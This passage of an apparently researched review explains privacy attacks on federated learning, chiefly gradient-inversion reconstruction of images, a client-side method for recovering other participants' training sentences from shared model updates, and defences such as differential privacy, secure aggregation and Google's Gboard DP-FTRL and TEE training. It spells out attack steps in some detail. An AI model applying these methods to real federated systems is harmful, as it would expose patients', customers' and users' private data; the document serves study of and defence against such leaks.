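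The client has to compute gradients on the same data for about a dozen rounds. That is plausible in a consortium of hospitals or banks but not for phones, which seldom return for a second round. The client also has to accept whatever model the server sends. A client that inspected the model would easily spot a first layer of 1,000 neurons with identical weights. Valadi and colleagues leave malicious servers out of their study partly because clients can detect such tampering, but detection protects only the clients that check for it.

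### Do the findings conflict?

Valadi and colleagues tested how well an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct photographs using optimisation attacks on the kinds of image model that people deploy. They made the conditions easy for the attacker, with a single image, a single training step and a known label. They attacked five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. Only the attack on Swin-T recovered rough shapes and colours, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its output almost to noise. The attacks on the other four recovered a faint overall colour at most. They conclude that such reconstruction is improbable on modern models in their normal configuration.

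Small design choices could greatly affect how much a network leaked. Two versions of an older network, ResNet-18, had the same depth and width and differed only in the order of operations within each block, but only one leaked recognisable images. Batch normalisation partly explains the difference. It rescales the signals inside a network by their average and spread over the current batch, so the rescaling depends on the images the attacker is trying to find. This makes it harder to work backwards from the gradient. When clients used fixed averages instead, the resistant ResNet-18 became vulnerable. So did one of three object detectors, YOLOv8-nano, although people do not normally train it with fixed averages.

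To show that their attack was not simply weak, the researchers first improved it. Clients that use batch normalisation often send back running averages, which by default consist of nine parts of the old value and one part of the new batch. The server knows the old value, so it can compute the average for the client's own batch as

10 × (updated running average) − 9 × (old running average)

Earlier attacks had used the running average as it stood. Matching the exact value gave better reconstructions on ResNet-18.

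Another test takes less computation because it does not require a full attack. It moves in small steps from random noise to the true image, and at each step compares the move towards the true image with ten random moves of the same length. For the three detectors in normal training, at least one random move improved the gradient match more than the move towards the true image in 88 to 97% of comparisons, so a search that starts from noise has almost nothing to guide it towards the true image. Two classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, passed this test in small-image versions but still resisted the full attack, perhaps because many different images fit their gradients about equally well.

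These results are strong but cover few cases. Each setting used one target image, and the researchers chose the ImageNet image because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. At full ImageNet resolution, they could not distinguish vulnerable models from resistant ones with their step-by-step test. They gave the attacker no image generator or other learned knowledge of what the pictures look like. An earlier attack, GradViT, had used such knowledge to rebuild full-size images from a vision transformer. The researchers also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, but they have published their attack code for others to test.

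Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi seem to have found the opposite. They report that a passive attacker can use a single FedSGD gradient to recover 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attacker recovered 99.7% of the images in a batch of 64 and 94.7% in a batch of 128, but only 17.5% in a batch of 256. For batches of 128 from other datasets, recovery ranged from all of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, to less than 2% of handwritten digits.

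Their network was also very different from the ones that Valadi and colleagues attacked. It had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons connected directly to the pixels, a design few engineers would use to classify ImageNet photographs. The passive tests used random initial weights, although the phrase "honestly trained network" appears in the abstract.

Modern image models usually begin with a convolution, which applies the same small filter at many positions in the image. The gradient for a filter adds up the contributions from all these positions, so dividing its weight part by its bias part gives a weighted average of small patches instead of the image. ViT-B/16, for example, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and treats them all with the same weights. For an analytic attacker, a single photograph is therefore like a batch of 196 inputs, and this layer has no ReLU to remove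 any patch's contribution. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work. The same division can be applied to a fully connected layer deeper in the network, but the attacker would still have to turn that layer's inputs, which are intermediate signals, into pixels.

The number of local training steps explains less of the difference. Both groups tested a single step. More steps normally make an optimisation attack harder, so the failures that Valadi and colleagues report would probably persist. Extra steps offer little protection for a fully connected network, however. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive attack that relies on the layer's weight gradient being the product of two tables, one of images and one of cⱼ values. ReLU sets about half of the cⱼ values to zero, so the attack looks for the way of splitting the product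 that yields enough zeros. It still worked when clients took 75 steps, going through 150 images 15 times in batches of 30. On a network with 4,000 neurons per layer, it produced good copies for 92% of the clients' data sets.

| Work | Attacker | Network | Local steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Honest-but-curious server | Modern ImageNet classifiers | One | Rough copy of a single image from one model in five |
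| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Honest-but-curious server | Fully connected first layer, 1,000 neurons, random weights | One | 94.7% of 128 ImageNet images, 17.5% of 256 |
| Bakarsky and colleagues | Honest-but-curious server | Fully connected, 4,000 neurons per layer | 75 | Good copies for 92% of sets of 150 small images |
| Diana and colleagues | Malicious server | Fully connected, 1,000 neurons in the first layer | One per round | All of 2,048 census records within 11 rounds |

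In both studies, the passive attacker sees a single client's update. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates, but the math behind the attacks would still apply, because in FedSGD the weighted sum of several clients' gradients is the gradient of one large batch. If ten clients each used 60 ImageNet photographs, the batch would contain 600, and at that size the passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered only 1.9%. A malicious server that set the biases without any sample data recovered 59%, although under secure aggregation it would not learn whose photographs they were.

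The two studies are therefore consistent. An honest-but-curious server is unlikely to rebuild photographs from a modern image model by gradient matching alone, but it has a good chance of recovering the inputs of a fully connected network that trains on small batches. Such networks are rarely used for photographs but are common for tabular data, so a hospital's spreadsheet may be at greater risk than its scans, even though many people think this data is harder to steal.

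### Adapters and the choice of architecture

A client that trains only a LoRA adapter sends far fewer numbers than one that trains the whole model, which should make reconstruction harder. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studied this for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Extra numbers called positional embeddings encode where each patch belongs. LoRA normally freezes them, so the client sends no gradient for them, and existing attacks tend to return the right patches in the wrong places.

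From the start of the new attack, the server specifies a slightly different model, with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The gradients of these embeddings help the attacker put the patches in order. The attacker also searches only among pictures that an image generator can produce, which rules out most meaningless ones.

For single images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the change raised average reconstruction quality from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels. On this scale, a gain of 10 decibels means the squared error per pixel falls to a tenth. On photographs of cars, quality rose from 9.0 to 20.8 decibels, even though the generator had learned from a different collection of car pictures. For batches of four CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 12.1 to 21.0 decibels, but for batches of 16 or more the improvement was small. When clients held 16 images and took two to eight local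 steps, the new attack reached only 13.1 to 13.6 decibels, which is worse than the older attack's result on a single image after a single step. The abstract's statement that the gains persist in FedAvg is true relative to the older attack, but the reconstructed pictures are poor.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol and supplies a model that works well. In their tests, the altered model classified 97.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 97.7% for the ordinary one. Valadi and colleagues consider a server malicious if it changes the model to extract more data. But someone has to choose the architecture, and trainable positional embeddings have a legitimate use. A client could inspect this model closely and find nothing wrong, so the argument that clients can detect tampering is weak here.

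Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gradients left almost nothing recognisable in the reconstructed images, whereas limiting the size of the gradient without adding noise made little difference. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, explain why noise protects images and why it reduces accuracy. If a small change to an image changes its gradient by at most a fixed multiple of that change, an image that fits the noisy gradient must differ from the real one by at least the size of the noise divided by that multiple. But the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, and noise of a constant size eventually swamps it, so training settles at a higher error. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient and in proportion to its size, which preserves the direction of improvement. Their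 bound applies to an attacker who fits the noisy gradient exactly, so one who allows for the noise or has a good image generator might get closer to the real image.

### Is an update personal data?

In Europe, the feasibility of reconstruction also has legal consequences. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to information about people who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The European Data Protection Board applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, which says that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant, and that national authorities should assess this case by case. The opinion covers models, not the updates that clients exchange during training, but the same reasoning would make a single client's update harder to treat as anonymous than the shared model,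 because the update depends much more on that client's data.

Valadi and colleagues describe a review by Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, of a pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to train a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. IMY concluded that the providers' local model weights might contain sensitive information, and that one provider could possibly, though not easily, reconstruct the other's data. The project went no further as a result. In 2026 a Swedish government inquiry took a more favourable view of federated learning, provided that organisations assess the specific risks. The experiments on image models would not be enough to assess the risks of the heart-failure project, because it used tabular data. If its model began with a fully connected layer, the analytic attacks would be more relevant evidence.

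## One participant reading another's text

The attacks on the keyboard and on photographs mostly rely on a single client's update, which normally only the server sees. In November 2026, Omkar Shrikanth and colleagues at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Goa described an attack that any member of a federated group can carry out. Their paper, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, shows how an honest-but-curious client can recover other clients' sentences word for word by comparing two versions of the shared model. The clients jointly fine-tune all the parameters of a language model, which means they continue training an existing model on their own texts.

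### Subtracting one's own share

Every client receives the shared parameters at the start of a round, θ₀, and again at the end, θ₁. If the server averages the clients' gradients and applies the result with learning rate η, the average gradient is

G = (θ₀ − θ₁) / η

The attacker knows its own gradient, g. With c clients in the round, the average gradient of the others is

R = (c × G − g) / (c − 1)

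Suppose three clients train a single parameter with a learning rate of 0.1, and its value falls from 2.0 to 1.7. The average gradient is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, so the three gradients add up to 9. If one client is the attacker and its own gradient was 5, the other two add up to 4 and average 2. With one parameter, the attacker can't determine the two individual gradients, which could be 1 and 3 or −6 and 10. A language model has millions or billions of parameters, and the attacker looks for patterns across them.

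The attacker needs to know the learning rate and the number of clients, which members of a consortium would usually agree on in advance. If the server gives larger clients more weight, the attacker also needs to know its own weight. The paper calls this arrangement FedAvg, but in its main tests each client sends one gradient, as in FedSGD.

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already used this subtraction to learn facts about another participant's texts. When two participants trained a model on reviews of health services, one could tell almost perfectly which kind of doctor the other's reviews concerned from the words whose entries in the model had changed. The attacker could also test whether the other participant held a particular review. With batches of 32 reviews, 92% of the positive answers were right, but with batches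 of 512 only 62% were. Reconstructing unknown sentences is harder, because the words of several hundred sentences can be combined in a vast number of ways.

### Why earlier attacks hit a limit

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) had already recovered whole batches of text almost exactly, but its attacker is the server, which sees one client's gradient. The attack targets transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. It is 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama-2 7B.

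The first attention layer, where tokens start to exchange information, multiplies every embedding by the same matrix. Each column of that matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the batch consists of two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these, the third number equals the first plus the second. For example, 2 × (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 1). The attacker doesn't know the weights but can work out this rule from the gradient's columns and test the whole vocabulary against it. A token with embedding (1, 2, 0) breaks the rule, so it was not in the batch.

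If the batch does contain that third token, weighted sums of the three embeddings can produce any three numbers, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test. In general, the test works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension.

DAGER repeats the test at the second layer to put the tokens in order. In a model that processes text from left to right, the second layer's input at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time and keep only the beginnings that pass the test.

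Petrov and colleagues measured the results with ROUGE-1, a score for the overlap between the recovered and original words, where 100 is perfect. On sentences from film reviews, the limit shows clearly:

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (d = 768) | Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

Larger models therefore leak more text to this attack. But a client only sees everyone's tokens mixed together. If 16 clients each train on 64 sentences of 16 tokens, the average covers 16,384 tokens, four times the hidden dimension of a model the size of Llama-2 7B.

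### Finding the tokens

Shrikanth and colleagues get past this limit with a method that depends on the number of distinct tokens instead of the total. They start with the model's input table, which holds the embeddings. When the model has a separate output table, as Gboard's newer models do, the attacker can identify tokens by checking which input rows changed, however long the text is. In one test, this identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives. Tokens that appear only at the end of sentences never serve as inputs, so the attacker looks for them in the output table.

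For each token on the list, the attacker then computes a "token direction". This is the gradient of the error with respect to the output of the model's first block, summed over every place the token occurred. It contains information about the words that came next.

This step requires a particular architecture, called parallel residual, in which each block runs its attention layer and its feed-forward layer side by side. The feed-forward layer in the first block then receives each token's embedding before any mixing with its neighbours, so it responds to "the" in the same way every time. The attacker can work out these responses from the shared parameters. The gradient of the layer's output matrix is

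Σ (direction of token) × (response to token)

with one term for each distinct token. The gradient and the responses are known, and the attacker solves for the directions by least squares, the standard method for fitting unknowns to a set of equations.

A thousand occurrences of "the" add only one unknown. The equations can have a unique solution as long as the number of distinct tokens is no greater than the width of the feed-forward layer, which is usually four times the hidden dimension.

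### Building, checking and peeling

The attacker next assembles candidate sentences from the listed tokens. A clue to their order comes from the output table. In the keyboard attack, the gradient of a word's bias was its expected number of occurrences minus its actual number. The gradient of a word's row in the output table has the same form, but each term is multiplied by h, the list of numbers in which the model condenses the preceding text. With its sign reversed, and leaving out the weights from averaging, the row is

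(sum of h over the places where this word came next) − (sum of p × h over all places)

where p is the probability the model gave the word at each place. If the attacker feeds the model the correct beginning of a client's sentence, the resulting h is one of the terms in the first sum for the word that really followed. The row should therefore point in a similar direction to h. The second sum contributes a similar background to every row, and the attacker removes much of it by subtracting what the rows have in common.

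The search starts a sentence from every token on the list and tries every listed token as the next one. It scores each continuation by this similarity plus a small bonus for text that is likely under the language model, and keeps the four best partial sentences at each step. In a test where the full attack recovered 100 sentences, it recovered none without the similarity score and 48 without the bonus for likely text.

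Most of the resulting candidates are wrong, so the attacker checks them against the gradient. Suppose a candidate contains the word "invoice", and training on this sentence alone would give the word's input row a gradient of (4, −2). If the observed gradient is (0.04, −0.02), it matches at a scale of 0.01, and the same scale should also fit the word's token direction. If another client's sentence also contains "invoice", the observed gradient mixes both contributions and will usually fit no scale. The attacker accepts a candidate if at least three of its tokens match at nearly the same scale and one of them is close to the end. The second condition rules out half-complete sentences. Sentences with rare words, such as names and numbers, should be the easiest to confirm, and they are often the most sensitive.

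Finally, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from R and starts again with what is left. If the batch contained both sentences with "invoice" and the attacker has removed one, the word can now help to confirm the other. In a test with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and four clients that each held 32 short film-review texts, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences. Seven later passes each recovered more sentences, bringing the total to 100, with no false ones.

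### How much the attack recovered

Shrikanth and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimensions are 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The texts came from film reviews, medical papers and e-mails of the energy company Enron. Most were cut to 8 or 16 tokens, so a "sentence" is often a fragment of about a dozen words. From one average over 128 Enron texts, the attack recovered a postal address, telephone numbers and a note about a visit to a named doctor.

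The attack exactly recovered up to 80.2% of sentences when the number of tokens in the combined text was four times the model's hidden dimension. Among the listed settings, only GPT-J-6B with 16 clients and 64 sentences each has that ratio, so the figure corresponds to about 820 of 1,024 sentences. The rate could be higher at lower ratios. At a ratio of 2.7, the attack recovered 123 of 128 Enron sentences with Pythia-160M.

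The attack also takes little computation. With 64 sentences of 16 tokens each, it recovered at least 84% of them in 11 to 19 minutes on a single graphics processor.

The attack recovers a smaller share of the text as the combined batch grows, and the drop is about the same whether the extra text comes from more clients or from larger batches. With 512 film-review texts of 8 tokens, it recovered 43.2% in one case and 40.8% in the other. In the largest tests, with up to 65,536 tokens, recovery approached zero. The attack would probably fail in a round with thousands of phones, and it might also fail in a round where each hospital trains on all its records instead of one small batch. Recovery did not change across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. However, the check tolerates errors of only about half a percent, so the model's parameters can hardly have changed during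 those steps, and longer local training could give a different result.

Longer texts also caused errors. The abstract reports 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack returned was genuine, and this held with more clients or larger batches. With 32 Enron e-mails, the attack recovered everything at length limits of 16 to 48 tokens, but precision fell to 80% at 64 tokens and to 66.7% at 96, where one in three returned sentences was wrong. Recovery also dropped sharply at 96 tokens, even though the combined text was at most four times the model's hidden dimension, the same ratio as in the headline result.

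The architecture is a more serious restriction. GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models run attention and the feed-forward layer one after the other, so the feed-forward layer's response to a token depends on the token's neighbours, and the equations for the token directions no longer hold. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack returned 57 sentences across all datasets and batch sizes, 38 of them exact, and found none in batches of 512. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32 sentences. GPT-2 also uses the same table for input and output, which makes the list of tokens much less precise. According to the paper, such shared tables are standard in small models built for devices.

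Clients that train only LoRA adapters are another obstacle, because they normally freeze the tables and feed-forward matrices that this attack reads. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing attacks for concentrating on full fine-tuning when most federated language models train adapters. But adapters don't rule out text recovery. DAGER scored about 95 against LoRA matrices with a rank (inner dimension) of 256. Its limit then depends on the rank instead of the hidden dimension, so an adapter of rank 8 would allow fewer than eight tokens. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) describes a server-side attack designed to cope with the information missing from adapter gradients.

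### Did the older attacks really recover nothing?

Shrikanth and colleagues compared their method with DAGER and two other attacks, and report that none of the three recovered a single exact sentence in any setting. The theory predicts this for DAGER on batches above the hidden dimension, but the comparison also includes small batches below it, where Petrov and colleagues had reported nearly perfect scores.

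Much of the gap comes from the scoring. A model that learns to predict the next token never uses the last token of a sentence as an input, so DAGER cannot recover it. A sentence that is complete except for its last token fails exact matching, although it would score highly on ROUGE. Petrov and colleagues had pointed out this limitation, and mostly tested models that classify sentences, where every token is an input. Shrikanth and colleagues also stopped each DAGER search after ten million candidates, recorded the run as zero and discarded incomplete sentences, which would lower DAGER's partial scores too.

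Other groups have had more success with DAGER. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, ran it on GPT-J-6B, one of the models in the disputed comparison, and measured ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the right order. DAGER scored 100 on batches of four film-review sentences and 87.1 on batches of 16. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reports ROUGE-1 scores between 85.8 and 93.7 for DAGER on Google's Gemma 3 4B, with the last token left out of the scoring. The zeros below the limit are therefore weak evidence of how much private text DAGER would expose.

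The new attack's advantage above the limit is more convincing, although others had already recovered partial text there. Li and Li's method, SOMP, scored 76.4 on batches of 16 long film reviews. Each batch could contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice GPT-J's hidden dimension. SOMP generates a pool of candidate sentences and repeatedly picks the one whose gradient best fits what remains of the total, which is close to peeling. Shrikanth and colleagues also search for new candidates after each subtraction and require an exact match. Their result for SOMP comes from their own reimplementation because they had no code from Li and Li.

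### Noise, clipping and secure aggregation

Clipping, which shrinks any update above a fixed size, had no effect on the new attack because it multiplies all the numbers in an update by the same factor, which doesn't change the result of the check. Random noise reduced recovery from 100 sentences to zero at every level the researchers tried. Recovery also fell to zero when the server used FedAdam, a method that adjusts the step for each parameter separately. In the first round, FedAdam keeps little more than the sign of each number in the gradient. The researchers warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

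The same caution applies to noise, because a little of it can defeat one attack and leave the text recoverable by another. Kalikman and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 reduced DAGER's score to zero, and so did storing the gradients at lower precision. DAGER checks whether each token passes a strict test. Their own attack, TIGER, uses the same information more flexibly. It starts from random embeddings, gradually adjusts them to fit the gradients of 15 layers at once, then picks the nearest real tokens. With a hundred times as much noise, TIGER still scored 71.1 on single sentences of 16 tokens, though only 19.4 on batches of eight. Noise at this level barely affected how well the model learned. TIGER has the same hidden-dimension limit as DAGER, so it would not help a client facing a large mixture.

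*AEGIS* (2026) reports the opposite for DAGER, which still worked in its tests with noise of 0.1. The two groups appear to have tested different attacks under the same name. The version in *AEGIS* also uses the gradient of the embedding table, which the original does not, and it ranks tokens as well as testing them. *AEGIS* proposes a defence that freezes the attention layers and adds noise to the embedding table and one of the two feed-forward matrices. This reduced word recovery to almost nothing without making the model less accurate. The defence does not add noise to the other feed-forward matrix, from which Shrikanth and colleagues compute their token directions, but it would distort the input rows they need for checking. Neither group tested this defence against that attack.

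Secure aggregation does not stop this attacker. The server still sends out the same new model, so the formula for R is unchanged. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) explains that the cryptographic guarantee covers everything except what the combined update reveals, and *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) treats what that update reveals as a separate question. The attacking client needs only the combined update, but it doesn't learn who wrote a recovered sentence unless the text identifies the writer or the group has only two members.

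Differential privacy protects against this attacker, but it is hard to use in a small group. When Melis and colleagues used it to protect each participant's whole contribution, their joint model failed to learn, because the method was designed for thousands of users. The attack works well only in small groups, where the noise added for differential privacy also does the most damage to the model.

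## Google's changes to Gboard training, 2022 to 2026

Gboard trains on thousands of phones in every round, so it can tolerate much more of this noise than a small group can. Since 2020 Google has published details of how it protects the keyboard's users. Its first protections guarded against leaks from the finished model. If that model has learned one user's address, a stranger with a copy of the model might be able to extract the address.

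### Testing what a model has memorised

Language models can memorise text that appears only once in their training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", it supplied the remaining digits. The model was too small to store the whole dataset, and the researchers had stopped training before it began to overfit, so neither spare capacity nor excessive training explains the result.

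Their test for this risk uses canaries, which are random phrases that developers plant in the training data. After training, the developers rank each canary against all the phrases they could have planted instead, from most to least likely under the model. The canary's "exposure" is

log₂(number of possible phrases) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the canary contains a random nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities. If the model ranks the true number first, the canary's exposure is about 30, the maximum. An exposure of 10 means the true number ranks in about the top thousandth. Even a top-ranked canary may never appear in ordinary use, because the model may rate a different first digit as more likely, but an attacker could search for it.

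Carlini and colleagues applied the test to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in e-mails. A canary planted 10,000 times among a billion word sequences reached an exposure of 10, which was too low for their method to extract it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same measure to fine-tuned language models.

Federated learning somewhat reduces memorisation even without added noise. *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2020) compared it with ordinary central training in a simulation. After central training, the model ranked 52 to 54 of 90 canaries above two million random alternatives. After federated learning, it did so for 19 to 26. The reduction depended on keeping each user's text together. When the researchers shuffled the text among users before running FedAvg, the model memorised 65 to 69 canaries,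 more than with central training.

*Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google then ran the test on a live Gboard model for Spanish, trained with clipping and added noise. Google created 189 artificial phones to train alongside real ones. Each artificial phone held 200 sentences, including copies of a canary made of five random Spanish words. The attacker knew the first two words and looked for the other three among the model's five most likely completions.

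The test recovered none of the nine canaries that were on only one phone, even when the phone held nothing else. It recovered all six canaries that appeared at least 14 times on each of 16 phones. The test was harsh because each artificial phone took part in training about 1,150 times, ten to a hundred times as often as a real one. The result for 16 phones shows a limit of differential privacy, which hides one user's contribution but gives very little protection to a phrase that many users share. This is partly intended, since a keyboard has to learn common phrases.

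A test can rule out only the attacks that somebody tries. Ramaswamy and colleagues could not add a formal guarantee, because the calculation required the server to pick phones uniformly at random from a population of known size. In practice, phones connect when they are idle and charging. If the assumption had held, ε would have ranged from 3.3 for ten million phones to 9.9 for two million. They also assumed that the server was trustworthy, so they considered only attacks by people who receive the model.

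### A formal guarantee for the finished model

In February 2022 Google announced a Spanish next-word model with a privacy guarantee of ρ = 0.81 in zCDP, where a smaller ρ means more privacy. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, knew of no earlier production neural network trained directly on user data and released with a formal privacy guarantee. Their method, DP-FTRL, works regardless of how the server chooses phones. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a family of training algorithms.

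Each phone first clips its update to a maximum length C. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares of the update's numbers. If it exceeds C, the phone multiplies every number by C divided by the length. With C = 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The server then sets the noise in proportion to C.

If the server added independent noise in every round, the total noise after 2,000 rounds would be √2,000, or about 45, times as large as in one round. DP-FTRL makes later noise partly cancel earlier noise. This improves the model because its parameters depend on the running total of all the updates, so noise does little harm if it is soon canceled.

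The 2022 version draws noise for blocks of rounds. Over four rounds, the server draws one value for round 1, one for rounds 1 and 2 together, one for round 3 and one for all four. The running total contains only the values for the largest blocks that make up the rounds so far:

| After round | Noise in the running total |
|---|---|
| 1 | Value for round 1 |
| 2 | Value for rounds 1–2 |
| 3 | Value for rounds 1–2 + value for round 3 |
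| 4 | Value for rounds 1–4 |

Between the third and fourth rounds, the server adds one noise value and removes two. Over 2,000 rounds, the running total never contains more than ten noise values. Each value has to be larger than in the simple scheme, because one phone's update can fall into 11 blocks of different lengths and each block needs enough noise to mask it. But if each phone takes part once, the accumulated noise never exceeds about 10.5 times the single-round level, compared with 45 times when the server uses fresh noise each round to give the same guarantee. A newer version, MF-DP-FTRL, replaces the fixed blocks with a pattern of correlations that the developers optimise for the training run.

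The guarantee also depends on how often the same phone takes part. Each phone records when it last took part and waits a fixed time before connecting again. For the 2022 Spanish model, the wait was 24 hours, and training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. Xu and colleagues later extended the wait to 144 hours and trained for 1,900 rounds. With the same noise setting and number of phones per round, ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

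They published the figures for several models from 2023:

| Next-word model | Rounds | Wait between rounds | Most rounds for one phone | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 2,800 | 48 hours | 7 | 1.31 |
| US English, secure aggregation | 1,360 | 144 hours | 2 | 0.25 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 144 hours | 3 | 0.35 |
| Spanish (Spain), secure aggregation | 1,750 | 144 hours | 4 | 0.52 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 48 hours | 8 | 1.86 |

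Portugal's model has the weakest privacy guarantee in the table, although it trained for the fewest rounds. Google estimated that only 830,000 phones were available there, so the server had to select the same phones more often. Users of widely spoken languages therefore tend to get better privacy from the same method.

The guarantee limits what anyone can learn about a user from the finished model, and what Google engineers can learn from the intermediate versions. It covers each phone separately. Under zCDP, ρ for a group of phones grows with the square of the group's size, so it can be four times as high for a person who types on two phones. The guarantee did not protect users from the server's operator, who could still have recovered words from individual updates, as in the attack on the 2022 keyboard.

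### Secure aggregation in 2023

The US English model of June 2023 was the first Gboard language model to combine DP-FTRL with secure aggregation. It had a stronger privacy guarantee than the earlier model, with a ρ of 0.25 instead of 1.31. The improvement came from training for half as many rounds and having no phone take part more than twice, not from secure aggregation. For Spanish, the model trained with secure aggregation had a weaker guarantee than the one trained without it. Secure aggregation added protection from an honest-but-curious server.

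Combining the two techniques required extra steps because the masks in secure aggregation work on whole numbers, but an update consists of fractions. Each phone clips its update, multiplies it by a large constant, mixes the numbers so that none is unusually large, and rounds them. Rounding can make a clipped update slightly longer than C, so Xu and colleagues used a slightly higher limit when they calculated ρ. Training was also notably slower.

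The server still saw the exact sum for each round, since it added the noise itself. The white paper by Zhang and colleagues groups the model with a technique in which phones add noise before they send anything, but Xu and colleagues state that they did not use it. Google had used that technique for the model behind Android's text-selection feature, which, according to Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, gained a formal guarantee that applies before an honest-but-curious server sees any user data. Under either arrangement, a malicious server could still surround one real phone with fake ones, although noise added on the phones would leave that user some protection.

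By February 2024 Google had more than 30 Gboard language models with formal differential privacy guarantees. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) report ε values for these models from 0.994 to 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They call a guarantee strong at ε = 1 and reasonable at ε = 10, so the weakest, at 13.69, met neither standard. The strongest guarantee required large populations, more than 12,000 phones per round, and a limit of two rounds per phone. They list only two next-word models with secure aggregation, US English and Spanish for Spain. Users of the other next-word models relied mainly on access controls and company policy for protection against the server's operator.

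### Training on encrypted uploads

Until 2026 outsiders could not inspect the program on Google's server that combined the updates and added the noise, though a phone's owner could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone. In September 2026 Daly and colleagues described a replacement in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. The server trains the model inside TEEs, the protected areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator.

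Before uploading data, a phone gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in a group of TEEs. The phone checks that a public log lists the key service's software and an access policy. The policy contains the full training program and digital fingerprints of the software that will run it. The phone then encrypts its data and ties it to that policy. When a TEE on the server requests the decryption key, the key service checks the TEE's software through attestation and releases the key only if the software matches the policy. That server TEE can share the work with other TEEs after checking them in the same way.

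The program clips contributions and adds noise inside the TEE, and the operator sees only the results the program releases. A policy can also cap the privacy loss. In one example from the paper, the program stops if ρ would exceed 0.58.

Restarting an interrupted program could undermine this protection. An operator who could repeat one round many times, and receive a result with new noise each time, could average the results to remove most of the noise. The key service therefore records what the program has already released. For example, if a program that releases a model every ten rounds and saves its state after every round fails in round 206, it can restart from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205. It cannot restart from an earlier state, because it would then release the model for round 200 again.

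As long as the hardware works as intended, this protects against an operator that actively attacks the system as well as one that only inspects the data it receives. The operator cannot skip the noise or run a new program on data that phones have already uploaded. Surrounding one real upload with fake ones would reveal little about it, because the program adds enough noise to hide any single phone's contribution, whatever the other uploads contain. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round.

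Uploading is also much less work for a phone than training. When the older system trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but didn't finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Training came after those six days, so the difference in total time is smaller. An English model took three weeks in the new system, while the previous production model took two months.

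Having the data in advance also improves privacy. For one English model, the server had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round. It could run roughly 1,800 rounds before reusing any of them, so it used each upload at most three times in 5,000 rounds. In the older system, where the server depended on whichever phones were available, one phone could take part up to eight times. To reach ρ = 0.232, the older system would have needed a noise setting of 9.54, while the new one needed only 5.16.

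### What the lower ρ means

Daly and colleagues compared English models in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best new model had a ρ of 0.215, against 0.641 for the production model, after they recalculated the production model's figure for the same type of noise. Google describes this as a privacy budget three times smaller. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected were about the same for both models.

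The difference is less dramatic in terms of ε. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))
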